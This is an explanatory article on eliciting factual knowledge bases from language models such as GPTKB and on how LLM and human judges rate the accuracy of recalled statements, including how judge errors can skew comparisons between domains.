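# How accurate are the facts a language model recalls, and how does accuracy differ by domain?

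## How facts are drawn out of a language model in bulk

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a huge collection of documents. As a side effect, the parameters store many of the facts in those documents, so the finished model can name the capital of Austria without consulting a document or searching the web. Producing a stored fact in this way is called recall.

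People rely a good deal on language models to recall facts, and the models often fail. A recalled answer comes without a source, and a wrong birth date reads as fluently as a right one. A single accuracy figure would not help users much, since a model that does well on cities may do badly on football clubs. To measure accuracy in each domain, researchers need a large sample of the facts a model recalls from its parameters, in a form that they can check one by one.

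Facts are usually written as statements, or triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (Vienna, country, Austria) or (Vienna, area, 414.87 km²). The object can be another named thing, like Austria, or a plain value such as a number, a date or a phrase. A named thing can be the object of one statement and the subject of another, which links the two. A large collection of statements linked in this way is called a knowledge base. The best known is Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia maintained by volunteers, which had about 113 million things and 1.62 billion statements in late 2024.

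### From fixed questions to open lists

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced the idea of treating a language model as a knowledge base. Its test, LAMA, took facts from existing collections and turned each into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". A model counted as knowing a fact if it filled the gap correctly. The largest part of the test drew on 41 Wikidata predicates, with at most 1,000 facts for each. Every answer in the test had to be a single token from a shared vocabulary of about 21,000.

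Later tests used different models and questions, but their designers still chose the facts in advance. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) object that this creates an availability bias, a term Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman coined for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a test, this bias means that the results cover only what the designers thought to ask. Questions taken from Wikidata, for example, can show only whether a model recalls Wikidata's facts. They would miss the 84,000 statements about art styles and 24,000 about hobbies that Hu and colleagues obtained from one small model, because Wikidata has no predicates for them.

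The bias may also make models look more accurate than they are. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had models write encyclopedia articles from memory and could verify 74.7% of what gpt-5-mini produced on subjects that Wikipedia covers. That is more than 15 percentage points below the accuracy suggested by benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They consider the gap consistent with availability bias, but some of it could arise because picking the right option from a short list is easier than writing an article.

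Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, were the first to extract facts without starting from a list of them. They gave GPT-3 a single name, such as Alan Turing, and had it list the predicates that apply to him (educated at, place of birth). They used separate prompts to get the objects for each predicate, then used those objects as new subjects. To encourage abstention (returning nothing instead of guessing), they included worked examples in the prompts with the answer "Don't know", built from questions that GPT-3 had got wrong. In a trial on 20 subjects, this made the output more accurate but reduced it from 12.5 facts per subject to 10.2. They stopped two hops from the starting name because going further would have taken many more paid calls to the model, and a mistake tends to cause more mistakes in the facts derived from it.

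### The GPTKB procedure

Hu and colleagues built GPTKB, a knowledge base made entirely from what OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini could recall. They removed the two-hop limit. They also dropped the separate prompts for predicates and objects, which would have been far too slow at the scale they planned.

The procedure starts from one seed subject, Vannevar Bush, the American engineer whose 1945 essay *As We May Think* described a system of linked documents. The choice is a tribute and hardly affects the outcome, because general knowledge is so densely connected that almost any well-known seed leads to the same subjects. The prompt gives the model Bush's name and instructs it to "return all facts that you know for the subject" as a list of statements. Prompting a model for facts about a subject without giving it documents or search is called elicitation.

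Much of the prompt deals with the length of the list. In early trials without guidance, the lists were about equally long for every subject, although one would expect far more facts about Einstein than about a minor official. The prompt therefore specifies that a list may have 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones. If the model has no knowledge of the subject, it should return an empty list. Every list must include at least one statement with the predicate instanceOf, which gives the kind of thing the subject is (person, city, film), and a fact with several objects must be split into several statements.

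GPT-4o-mini then classifies the objects from the lists in batches, marking each as a named thing or as something else, such as a date or a long phrase. Only named things move on to the next step. Early attempts without a good filter drifted into vocabulary and translations. Ready-made programs for spotting names did poorly because they are designed for whole sentences.

Bush's list gives MIT as an affiliation and Everett, Massachusetts, as his birthplace. Both are named things, so they join the queue. When MIT's turn comes, it becomes the subject of the same prompt, and the new names in its list go into the next layer. The process finishes each layer before starting the next. Alan Turing appears two hops from Bush, and Kyoto appears at three. By the third hop, the names also include the Boston Tea Party, the Manhattan Project and *The Times*.

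Hu and colleagues stopped the process at the tenth layer, after prompting the model with 5.8 million names and receiving a non-empty list for 2.9 million. The other half were subjects on which the model abstained or phrases that were not names but had passed the filter. The run took only 27 hours because an OpenAI service accepted up to 100 batches of 10,000 names at once.

The raw output is untidy. It contained 788,000 different predicates, many of them variants such as instanceOf, InstanceOf and isA, and 103,000 different classes, meaning the objects of instanceOf statements. To merge them, a program ranks the predicates by how often they occur and compares each with all the more frequent ones, using a similarity score that a separate language model computes from the wording. The predicate joins its closest match if the score exceeds a threshold:

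threshold = 1.4 × log(uses of this predicate) / log(uses of the most common predicate), kept between 0.75 and 0.95.

The most common predicate, instanceOf, has about 3 million uses. Under the formula, a predicate with fewer than roughly 3,000 uses merges at a score of 0.75, while one with more than about 25,000 needs 0.95, so rare wordings disappear more easily than common ones. Merging left 567,000 predicates, and the same method left 4,715 classes. Predicates with similar wording can differ in meaning, so some errors in the finished knowledge base may come from the merging rather than the model's recall.

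The lists average 35 statements, but their lengths cluster at 10 (860,000 subjects) and 50 (66,000 subjects), two numbers that appear in the prompt. The length of a list therefore probably reflects the instructions at least as much as the amount the model has stored about the subject.

Two more versions followed. For *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to GPT-4.1, a much larger model and one of the strongest available in the summer of 2025. For version 2.0, described in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) rebuilt the procedure and drew the statements from GPT-5.1.

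| | Version 1 | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Source of the statements | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Statements | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Named things | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Predicates after merging | 567,000 | 381,000 | 208,000 |
| Classes after merging | 4,715 | 32,000 | 66,500 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
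| Cost of model calls | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |

A million statements therefore cost about $35 in version 1, $141 in version 1.5 and $182 in version 2.0. For version 1, Hu and colleagues put the cost at a hundredth of a cent per correct statement, compared with earlier estimates of $2 to $6 per statement for knowledge bases that people write by hand. Anyone can search or download the results on the project's website, GPTKB. For example, a visitor to version 1.5 could look up Singapore's Merlion statue, find 23 statements about it, and click through to its designer, Lim Nang Seng.

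### Munich the city and Munich the film

Versions 1 and 1.5 identify a thing by its name, which causes two kinds of error. The first is that one thing can appear under several names. Version 1 contains the river Elbe under at least five, among them "River Elbe" and "Elbe River", and gives its length as 1,094 km under three of them and 1,091 km under the other two. The search for duplicates covered only people, comparing their names, birth dates and shared statements. The second error is that several things can appear under one name. This is harder to repair afterwards, because the facts about the different things are already in one list. Disambiguation is the task of separating things that share a name and joining different names for one thing.

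Version 2.0 disambiguates entities while the knowledge base grows. Each entity has a number, a main name, a one-sentence description and a set of other names. Suppose the knowledge base already contains the city of Munich as E21335, described as the capital of Bavaria, with München as another name. GPT-5.1 then produces a list about the French actor Mathieu Amalric that includes (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich). The steps are as follows.

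1. The program retrieves the five stored things whose names are most similar, and presents them with their descriptions to a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, along with the statement about Amalric. GPT-5-mini must choose one of the five, "none of the above" or "unsure". A city is not an actor's notable work, so the right choice is none of the above.
2. GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new thing, with the statement as its clue: a historical drama film from 2005.
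3. The program runs a second comparison, this time only with things that have exactly the same name, and ranks them by how similar their descriptions are. This is for crowded names. The finished knowledge base has 309 separate things called "Faculty of Law", and the first five candidates could easily leave out the right one.
4. If nothing matches, the film enters the store under its own number, E854833.

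When the program asks GPT-5.1 for facts about the film, it puts the film's description in the prompt next to its name, so that the model lists facts about the film and not the city of Munich. The program uses the same comparison to join different names for the same thing. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper on the website, gives the example of (Emerald City, contrastsWith, The Big Apple), where the program correctly matched "The Big Apple" to New York City and stored it as another name for the city. The United States ended up with 128 names.

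These decisions are hard to make in parallel because each depends on earlier ones. If the program processes "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same time and neither is stored yet, it adds both as new. It therefore holds back similar names until it has dealt with the first, unless a name has already been through the process more than 50 times. This waiting probably accounts for a good part of the 70 days. The run was still far from complete when it ended. GPT-5.1 had received about a million subjects, and the remaining 600,000 or so entities appear only as objects.

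Identifying things by more than their names greatly changes the content. Version 2.0 contains 1.6 million things with 2.3 million names, and about 132,000 of the things share a name with another. Hu and colleagues found that if the same data used names as the only identifiers, the eurozone would have 365 members, compared with 30 in version 2.0. The true number is 21. Version 2.0 has too many partly because it lists some governments separately from their countries.

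Hu and colleagues checked the program's decisions by hand in four samples of 100. The program was right in 98 of the cases where it had joined two mentions with the same name, and in 91 of those where it had joined mentions with different names. One of the two same-name errors treated two noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga, who lived a century apart, as one person. All 100 pairs that the program had kept apart despite a shared name were different things. For the last sample, they took 100 things and searched the 20 most similar names for each, looking for duplicates the program had missed. They found none for 95 of the things, though this search would miss duplicates with very different names.

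Version 2.0 also changed the prompt, which now suggests 25 to 50 facts for popular subjects instead of 50 to 100. Because the model, the prompt, the treatment of names and the stopping point all changed between versions 1.5 and 2.0, a difference between the two knowledge bases cannot be attributed to the model alone.

### What one run leaves out

A statement that is missing from GPTKB may still be in the model. Petroni and colleagues made this point about LAMA in 2019. They used one sentence pattern per predicate, and other patterns sometimes worked better, so the test gave only a lower bound on the facts a model holds. Hu and colleagues accept the same limit for GPTKB, which relies on one prompt. Every spouse statement should have a counterpart in the other direction, but only 8,000 of the 318,000 in version 1 do, which gives an idea of how much can be missing. The lower bound is the number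 of correct statements, not the full count of 101 million, which includes false ones.

The same prompt also gives different lists on different runs. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about Vannevar Bush 100 times. The list had about 21 statements in 52 runs and about 38 in another 32. Ten runs produced output that the program could not read, and the paper does not account for the other six. The 52 shorter lists contained 79 distinct statements, so a typical one had just over a quarter of them, although some of the 79 state the same fact in different words. The average overlap between runs in this group was 0.67. GPTKB has 41 statements about Bush, which suggests that its single run gave one of the longer lists.

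Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested whole knowledge bases for stability. To keep this affordable, they used GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, and covered only three topics (ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 index of German shares). They ran each topic ten times without changing anything. The whole project cost about $80.

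All 30 runs ended because there were no new names left to ask about. A run would never end if the model kept inventing names. The sizes were fairly steady, with the Babylon runs averaging 1,670 named things and a standard deviation of 202, but the contents varied more. Giordano and Razniewski measured overlap as the number of names that two runs share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. The overlap was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the television series and 0.51 for the share index. For two lists of equal length, a value of 0.33 means that half the names on each list are also on the other. When near-identical wordings counted as matches, the figure for Babylon rose to 58% of names.

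Results for well-known things were more stable across runs. Among Babylonian names that are absent from Wikidata, 49% had a match in another run, compared with 72% among the quarter with the most Wikidata statements. But even Hammurabi, the most famous king of Babylon and the seed for these runs, received between 14 and 40 statements. The Celestial Bull, a creature of Mesopotamian myth, got seven statements in one run, the same seven in one other, and none in the remaining eight. The process moves from name to name, so a name is often missing because an earlier one that would have led to it never came up. This is why Tushratta, a king of Mitanni, appears in one run but not in another.

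Giordano and Razniewski then varied the conditions for Babylon:

- **Seed.** Ten different starting points, from Hammurabi to minor deities, gave an overlap of 0.33, the same as with no change at all.
- **Randomness.** The original runs used temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always take its most likely next word. Raising it to 1.0 barely mattered (0.32).
- **Language.** Prompts in ten languages gave very different results, from 412 named things in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian. The Italian, German and French runs had not finished after 96 hours and kept producing slight variations on names they already had. After machine translation into English the overlap was only 0.06, though clumsy translation explains some of that.
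- **Model.** Of five other models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70b finished in about an hour. Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7b did not finish in 96. Llama 4 Scout had by then produced 2.5 million statements, most of them invented, where GPT-4.1-mini had stopped at about 12,000.

These results don't show that a run without a topic limit would ever end, and so far none has. The Babylon runs took about 20 layers to finish, from which Giordano and Razniewski infer that an open run should complete a topic about 20 layers after first reaching it. Versions 1 and 1.5 stopped at layer 10, so by that rule neither can be complete on a topic as broad as Babylon, even one reached at the very start. They may well be complete on narrow topics like the share index, which took 8 layers.

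A partial remedy is to run the procedure several times and keep only what the runs have in common. Giordano and Razniewski kept the names that appeared in all of three runs and compared them with the names common to three other runs. Matches rose from 58% to 75%, but the list shrank from about 1,670 names to between 564 and 689. Three runs also cost three times as much as one, which would come to more than $42,000 at the scale of version 1.5. The Babylon knowledge base that they released contains statements that occur in at least three of the ten runs. They did not check whether those statements are true, and agreement between runs is weak evidence that they are, since a model can give the same wrong date ten times in a row.

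## How a statement is judged true, plausible or false

GPTKB has 100 million statements, too many to check, so its accuracy figures come from samples, most of them of 1,000 statements or fewer. A judge compares each sampled statement with evidence and gives a verdict. The judge is usually a person for small samples and a second language model for large ones. The verdict "true" means only that the judge found support in the evidence at hand, a test that misses some true statements and accepts some false ones. If these errors are more common in one domain than in another, measured accuracy can differ between the domains even when the tested model is equally accurate in both.

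### Three sets of verdicts

For version 2.0 of GPTKB, Hu and colleagues define four verdicts. A statement is true if web sources directly support it, and plausible if it is consistent with them but none of them states it. It is implausible if it is inconsistent with the sources, and false if they contradict it. Version 1 used the same four labels, but version 1.5 left out "implausible".

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) uses different labels for BeQu, a benchmark that asks models for everything they know about a subject. They come from textual entailment, a long-established task in which a program decides whether one text follows from another. A statement is entailed if the evidence implies it, contradicted if the evidence implies the opposite, and neutral if the evidence implies neither. The judge must also answer "neutral" when the passages disagree.

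| What the evidence does | GPTKB 1 and 2.0 | GPTKB 1.5 | BeQu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the statement | true | true | entailed |
| Fits the statement without attesting it | plausible | plausible | neutral |
| Fits badly, without a clear contradiction | implausible | no separate verdict | neutral |
| Contradicts the statement | false | false | contradicted |

The rows in the table are less comparable than they look, because the meaning of "plausible" changed between versions. Version 1's prompt adapts one from Adam and Kliegr (2024), *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, which offers three options: the text contains direct proof of the statement, the text contains "some indications of the truthfulness", or the statement definitely cannot be inferred from it. Hu and colleagues added a level for false statements. Under the original wording, a statement the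 text doesn't address belongs in the last option. Yet the judge called 61% of version 1's statements plausible and only 1% implausible, so it probably chose "plausible" for many statements on which it had found nothing. Version 2.0 makes this the official definition of "plausible".

### Five search results and a second model

In the automatic procedure for versions 1 and 1.5, a program sends a statement's subject and object, but not its predicate, to a search engine and keeps the snippets (short extracts) from the top five results. It passes these and the statement to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, which judges which verdict the snippets justify. For the statement (Merlion statue, designer, Lim Nang Seng) from version 1.5, a single snippet that names Lim Nang Seng as the statue's sculptor would be enough for "true".

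Llama is supposed to judge each statement only by the snippets and ignore what it recalls about Singapore. A judge that relied on recall could easily repeat the mistakes of the model under test, since both learned from much the same web pages. Recall is also a weak basis for checking facts. Adam and Kliegr asked an earlier Llama model whether the Czech president Václav Havel had received the Concordia Prize. It wrongly answered no from memory, but correctly answered yes when given a page listing his awards. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports results for general claims instead of triples. GPT-4o judged 53.2% of them correctly without evidence, while a system built on a much smaller model judged 76.4% correctly by searching the live web.

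A model that judges statements against evidence may still draw on its memory. Adam and Kliegr had a version of GPT-4 check the statement (bioluminescence, different from, phosphorescence) against a paragraph that does not mention phosphorescence. The model supplied its own explanation of phosphorescence and concluded that the paragraph supported the statement. Because the statement is true, this mistake is easy to miss. A judge that fills gaps this way will do so most easily for well-known subjects, which could make statements about them look better supported than they are.

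Hu and colleagues defend using a model as judge by noting that researchers generally regard textual entailment as solved. By 2020, models had reached 92% on SNLI, a popular test of the task, which is about as high as the errors in the test itself allow. This is only partly reassuring, because SNLI pairs one sentence with another, whereas Llama gets five fragments from the web, some of which may be about a different person with the same name. Entailment scores also don't measure how well the search works, and even a perfect judge cannot confirm a fact that is missing from the five results.

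### Fixed documents, a searching agent and people

BeQu checks statements against a fixed collection of documents for each subject, made up of the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages, instead of searching the web live. A program picks the ten passages closest in meaning to the statement, each at most 500 characters long, and Google's Gemma 4 26B judges the statement against them. Every model's statements are checked against the same evidence, and other researchers can repeat the test later, which they couldn't do with search results that change from week to week. However, the collection lacks many true facts. In a trial with 100 subjects, Giordano and Razniewski found that 20 web pages held on average only 41% of the information in 200 pages.

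For version 2.0, Hu and colleagues gave the judge more freedom by making it an agent, a model that can take several steps on its own. It writes its own search queries, collects evidence and then gives a verdict. It also receives the one-sentence description of the subject, which shows whether "Munich" means the city or the film. GPT-5.1 wrote both the descriptions and the statements, which could bias the judge in GPT-5.1's favour. Hu and colleagues therefore also ran a test without the descriptions.

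In that test they compared three judges:

| Judge | Search queries | True | Plausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | fixed pattern | 79.9% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | written by the judge | 76.2% | 19.2% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | written by the judge | 83.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

The share of statements judged true varies by less than eight percentage points among the three judges, but the share judged false is one in five for Llama 4 Scout and less than one in fifty for the other two. Hu and colleagues conclude that it matters a great deal whether the judge can write its own search queries. They may be right, but Llama 4 Scout is also a weaker model than the other two, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the search from that of the model.

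The share of statements judged false depends heavily on the judge. The automatic check of version 1.5, which used fixed queries and a Llama model, found 19.5% of statements false, while the agent found 0.5% false in version 2.0. Because the judges differed, these figures don't show a fortyfold improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1. The share of true statements is safer to compare, although it also depends on the judge.

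People can open a page, follow a link, or notice that two spellings refer to the same village, which an automatic procedure with five snippets cannot do. But people are slow, so their samples are small. For version 2.0, one of the paper's authors judged 200 statements, and another judged 100 of these again. They agreed on 90 of the 100.

Chance could account for most of that agreement. The two annotators called 94.5% and 90% of their statements true, and if they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on about 85 statements in 100. Most statements in version 2.0 are easy to confirm, so the 90% agreement rate is weak evidence of how well people agree on the difficult ones.

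### Hard cases

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, checked random difficult statements from version 1.5 by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify as correct. In 32 of these the object was wrong, though often close to the truth. For example, one statement names William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had served the 17th. Of the other 18, nine had a subject that did not exist, was ambiguous or was very obscure, and nine had a predicate that made no sense.

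One of the subjects was "John Stewart (British Army officer, died 1811)". A search for this name returns pages about many John Stewarts, so a judge might wrongly take a page about another man as supporting or contradicting the statement. The descriptions in version 2.0 reduce this risk, while in version 1.5 the judge has only the name.

Version 1.5 has about 978,000 statements with the predicate notableFor, and what a person is notable for is a matter of opinion. If the person did the thing and one web page praises it, a judge can call the statement true. Hardly any page could show it to be false, because a person can be notable for several things. But a person has only one birth date, so when a model gave 1977 as the birth year of the cinematographer Robbie Ryan, BeQu's judge could mark the statement as contradicted because Wikipedia has 1970. A domain full of dates will therefore tend to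 get more "false" verdicts than a domain full of achievements, even if the model is equally unreliable in both.

People also find such statements hard to judge. The annotator for version 2.0 marked (The Theory of Wages, mainSubject, unemployment) as false. The book, by the economist John Hicks, is about how labour markets determine wages. Unemployment is closely related to that subject, so a more lenient annotator might have chosen "plausible".

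A true statement can go unconfirmed when the retrieved passages lack the relevant detail. For example, a model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, which is part of Kolkata. BeQu's judge gave the statement a neutral verdict because its passages put the college in Kolkata but weren't specific enough to confirm Rajarhat. This will happen more often with obscure subjects, where the relevant detail may appear on only one page and the search may miss it.

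Version 1.5 contains the statement (Connections (TV series), hasMethod, tt0078588). The object is the series' ID in IMDb, the film and television database. GPT-4.1 probably recalled this correctly, but the program that merges similar predicates then replaced a sensible predicate with hasMethod, which is meaningless here. A search for the subject and object could well find the IMDb page, which links the two. A lenient judge would then accept the statement. A strict judge would reject it, which would count the merging program's error against GPT-4.1.

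*GraphMERT* (2025) deals with the same problem in medical statements that programs extract from text. A judge that checks only whether the fact appears in the text will pass malformed statements and inflate the score, so GraphMERT's judge must also confirm that the statement is logically sound. In a separate check, a model answers yes, no or maybe when asked whether each statement is valid. The GPTKB studies have no such check. The annotator for version 2.0 used "implausible" for (Victoria Street railway station, distanceFrom, Maitland railway station), where the object should be a distance. In version 1.5, a statement like this has to count as plausible or false.

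These cases show that the verdict "plausible" can cover true facts that the search missed, invented claims, and statements too vague for any evidence to settle. As an example of an invented claim, version 1 gives the cartoonist Jorge Cham a made-up spouse, and a page about his comics that mentions no marriage would neither confirm nor contradict it. A longer search would help with missing evidence but not with vagueness. Hu and colleagues report that most of the undecidable statements in version 1.5 were too vague to settle, because parts of them were incomprehensible.

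It isn't obvious whether to count plausible statements as right or wrong. Counting them as wrong penalises models for knowing obscure facts, but counting them as right rewards models for inventing claims that sound plausible. In version 1, 31% of the verdicts were true and 61% were plausible, so accuracy is 31% if plausible statements count as wrong and 92% if they count as right.

### How reliable the judges are

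The most direct check on the automatic procedure comes from version 1.5. Llama judged 1,000 random statements, and people judged 100.

| | Automatic (1,000 statements) | Manual (100 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 75.5% | 75% |
| False | 19.5% | 14% |
| Undecided | 5.0% | 11% |

Llama and the people judged almost the same share of statements true. People called fewer statements false and left more undecided, which fits the Llama models' tendency to choose "false" readily. But with only 100 manual verdicts, the 14% could easily be seven points higher or lower by chance, so the difference may not be real. For the same reason, the close match on true statements is partly luck. It is also only a match between totals, so it doesn't show that Llama and the people would agree on individual statements.

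Giordano and Razniewski tried seven models as the judge for BeQu and chose Gemma 4 26B, which agreed with human verdicts 83% of the time in a check of about 200 statements. Some of the remaining 17% may not affect BeQu's accuracy scores, because accuracy is the share of statements judged "entailed", and confusing "neutral" with "contradicted" does not change that share. The paper does not break down the disagreements by verdict.

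Across 20 models, 43.8% of the statements in BeQu were judged neutral and only 7.0% contradicted. Giordano and Razniewski treat the contradictions as model errors and the neutral verdicts as a limitation of the benchmark. As evidence, they note that the judge's written reason for 15% of the neutral verdicts was that the passages did not explicitly state the fact, as with Rajarhat.

But this explanation probably overstates the models' accuracy. Statements from all 20 models were checked against the same documents, yet the share judged neutral ranged from 15% for GPT-5 Nano to 76% for Gemma 3 12B. Some of that spread arises because GPT-5 Nano returns few facts, most of them presumably well documented. Still, a small model like Gemma 3 12B probably doesn't recall so many true facts that are missing from the documents. Many of its neutral statements are probably inventions that no document contradicts.

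Two other studies from 2026 tested judges on statements in triple form. In *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged facts that a program had extracted from documents. On 100 of these facts, its verdicts agreed well with those of people, with a kappa of 0.765 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). The task was fairly easy, though, because each fact came with a reference to its supposed source text, so nobody had to search the web for evidence.

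In the CREATE benchmark (Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026), models must find chains of facts that link two distant things, such as a racing driver and somebody's former partner. An open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, judges the statements. To test the judge, one author labelled 346 statements by hand, using web search. The judge rejected 94% of the false statements but recognised only 77% of the true ones, and only 52% of the statements it rejected were actually false. Its most common errors were misreading a name or a relation and lacking information about obscure subjects. A judge like this makes a model look less accurate than it is, especially on obscure facts.

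Adam and Kliegr provide the best evidence that a judge's errors depend on the subject matter. They used 1,719 true statements about genes, chemicals and diseases, and made the same number of false ones by replacing each statement's object with another. For every statement, the judge received the research abstract that the true version came from, so a poor search could not cause its errors. The judge was Llama 3 70B, the immediate predecessor of the model that judged versions 1 and 1.5.

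The judge passed 6% of the false statements and recognised only 44% of the true ones. The share it recognised varied widely by type of statement. It was 84% for statements that a genetic variant is associated with a disease and 11% for statements that a gene or its product is negatively correlated with a disease, though there were only 46 of the latter. The judge also passed 27% of the false statements about variants and diseases, and none of the 46 false statements in the other group.

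Many of the true statements the judge missed named the subject in slightly different words from the abstract, so the judge treated it as a different subject. When the judge passed a false statement, it was usually because the abstract supported one part of it. Adam and Kliegr counted a statement as passed only if the judge found direct proof, which kept the share of recognised statements low, and today's models would surely do better. But the same model with the same prompt was several times better at recognising true statements of one kind than of another, and that could also happen with places and sports.

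### How judge errors distort a comparison

A judge's reliability comes down to two rates: the share of true statements it passes and the share of false statements it passes. Here, passing a statement means giving it the verdict "true", so "plausible" counts as not passing. The two rates link the accuracy that a study observes to the real one:

observed accuracy = (real accuracy × share of true statements passed) + (share of statements that are really false × share of false statements passed)

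An invented example shows how this can affect a comparison between domains. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time about both places and sports. The judge marks 15% of false statements as true in both domains. It marks 95% of true statements about places as true, because places are well documented, but only 87% of those about sports, because pages on minor clubs and players are harder to find.

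| | Places | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Real accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True statements passed | 95% | 87% |
| False statements passed | 15% | 15% |
| Calculation | 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.15 | 0.80 × 0.87 + 0.20 × 0.15 |
| Observed accuracy | 79% | 72.6% |

The study would report that the model is 6.4 points better on places than on sports, but the whole gap would come from the judge. Possible causes include obscure subjects, shared names, and facts that have changed since the model's training, so that current web pages contradict a statement that used to be true.

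The figures from CREATE show the same distortion in practice, though not between domains. They imply that about 79% of the 346 statements were true. The formula gives an observed accuracy of about 62% for a judge that passes 77% of true statements and 6% of false ones.

Judge errors can also cancel out. If real accuracy is 75%, the judge from the example, at its rates for places, would report exactly 75% because it would miss as many true statements as it passed false ones, yet it would be wrong about 7.5% of all statements. The close match between the automatic and manual totals for version 1.5 is therefore compatible with a fair number of wrong verdicts, which need not cancel out within each domain.

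Anyone who knows the two rates can turn the formula around and correct the result:

real accuracy = (observed accuracy − share of false statements passed) / (share of true statements passed − share of false statements passed)

For sports this gives the correct accuracy, (0.726 − 0.15) / (0.87 − 0.15) = 0.80. But the correction needs the rates for each domain. If a researcher knew only that an average of 91% of true statements passed across the two domains, the correction would give 84% for places and 76% for sports, and the false gap between them would grow from 6.4 points to 8.4.

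Comparing models is less risky than comparing domains. Suppose a judge passes true statements more often than false ones, and both rates are the same for every model. Then the model with the higher real accuracy also gets the higher observed accuracy. Consistent with this, Wadhwa and colleagues found that the ranking of models in CREATE stayed the same when they changed the judge. But the domain can affect these rates, so observed accuracy may rank domains in the wrong order.

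Neither the GPTKB studies nor BeQu report the shares of true and false statements passed in each domain. Measuring the share for true statements to within three percentage points would take about 400 hand-checked true statements per domain, and the share for false statements would need a further sample. The manual check of GPTKB version 1.5 covered 100 statements in all.

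## How accurate the statements are overall

The share of statements judged true rose from 31% for GPT-4o-mini to 92.8% for GPT-5.1, in knowledge bases published about two years apart.

| Version, model and year | Judge | Statements checked | True | Plausible | Implausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B with five search results | 1,000 | 31% | 61% | 1% | 7% |
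| 1.5, GPT-4.1, 2025 | Llama 3.1 70B with five search results | 1,000 | 75.5% | 5.0% | no such label | 19.5% |
| 1.5, GPT-4.1, 2025 | people | 100 | 75% | 11% | no such label | 14% |
| 2.0, GPT-5.1, 2026 | agent that writes its own searches | 1,000 | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 2.0, GPT-5.1, 2026 | one person | 200 | 94.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Chance plays little part in these differences. With 1,000 statements, the true share is accurate to within about three percentage points.

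A statement can only be true if its subject exists, so Hu and colleagues also searched the web for a sample of subjects. They could verify 74% of them in version 1, 85.3% in version 1.5, and, in version 2.0, 92.3% by the automatic judge and 96% by hand, though for version 2.0 the checkers also had a description of each subject. In version 1, GPT-4o-mini had invented whole series of characters, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". Even among version 2.0's subjects that are missing from Wikidata, where one would expect the most inventions, they could verify 90.5%. One they could not verify was "God and Fatherland", supposedly the official English motto of the Colombian Air Force.

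### How much of the rise comes from better models

Between versions 1 and 1.5, the true share more than doubled and the false share nearly tripled. Both could grow because the plausible share fell from 61% to 5%. Excluding the plausible statements, 79.5% of the rest are true in both versions. GPT-4o-mini therefore did as well as GPT-4.1 when the judge reached a decision, but the judge reached one far less often for GPT-4o-mini's statements.

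GPT-4o-mini may have written statements that are hard to confirm. The second most common predicate in version 1 is the vague "features", with 2 million statements, whereas in version 1.5 it is locatedIn, followed by occupation and country. Plain values or phrases make up 64 million of the 101 million objects in version 1, but only 41 million of the 100 million in version 1.5. A judge with five search results can usually confirm which country a town is in, but not a wordy phrase about what a film features. GPT-4o-mini may also have invented more, and a "plausible" verdict is consistent with either explanation.

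The judging could also have changed between versions, since version 1.5 dropped a label. A smaller experiment suggests this was not the main cause. For version 1, Hu and colleagues compared three models on about 20,000 subjects each. They considered a full run with GPT-4o too expensive, at an estimated $825,000.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements confirmed | 38% | 69% | 78% |
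| Subjects confirmed to exist | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Subjects found in Wikidata | 78% | 83% | 88% |

The figures for GPT-4o-mini are higher than those for the whole knowledge base because they cover only the first five layers of version 1. Each model was asked about names from its own earlier answers, so the subjects differ between models. But the share of subjects found in Wikidata varies by only ten points, so better-known subjects probably explain little of the 40-point gap in confirmed statements. Llama 3.1 70B was the judge and might have been more likely to confirm its own statements, but GPT-4o still scored higher.

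The increase from version 1 to version 1.5 therefore comes mostly from using a better model, if "better" includes writing statements that are easier to check. It is little evidence of progress over time, because GPT-4o came out about a year before GPT-4.1 and scored about as well under version 1's conditions. Version 1's figure is low mainly because Hu and colleagues built that version with a small, cheap model.

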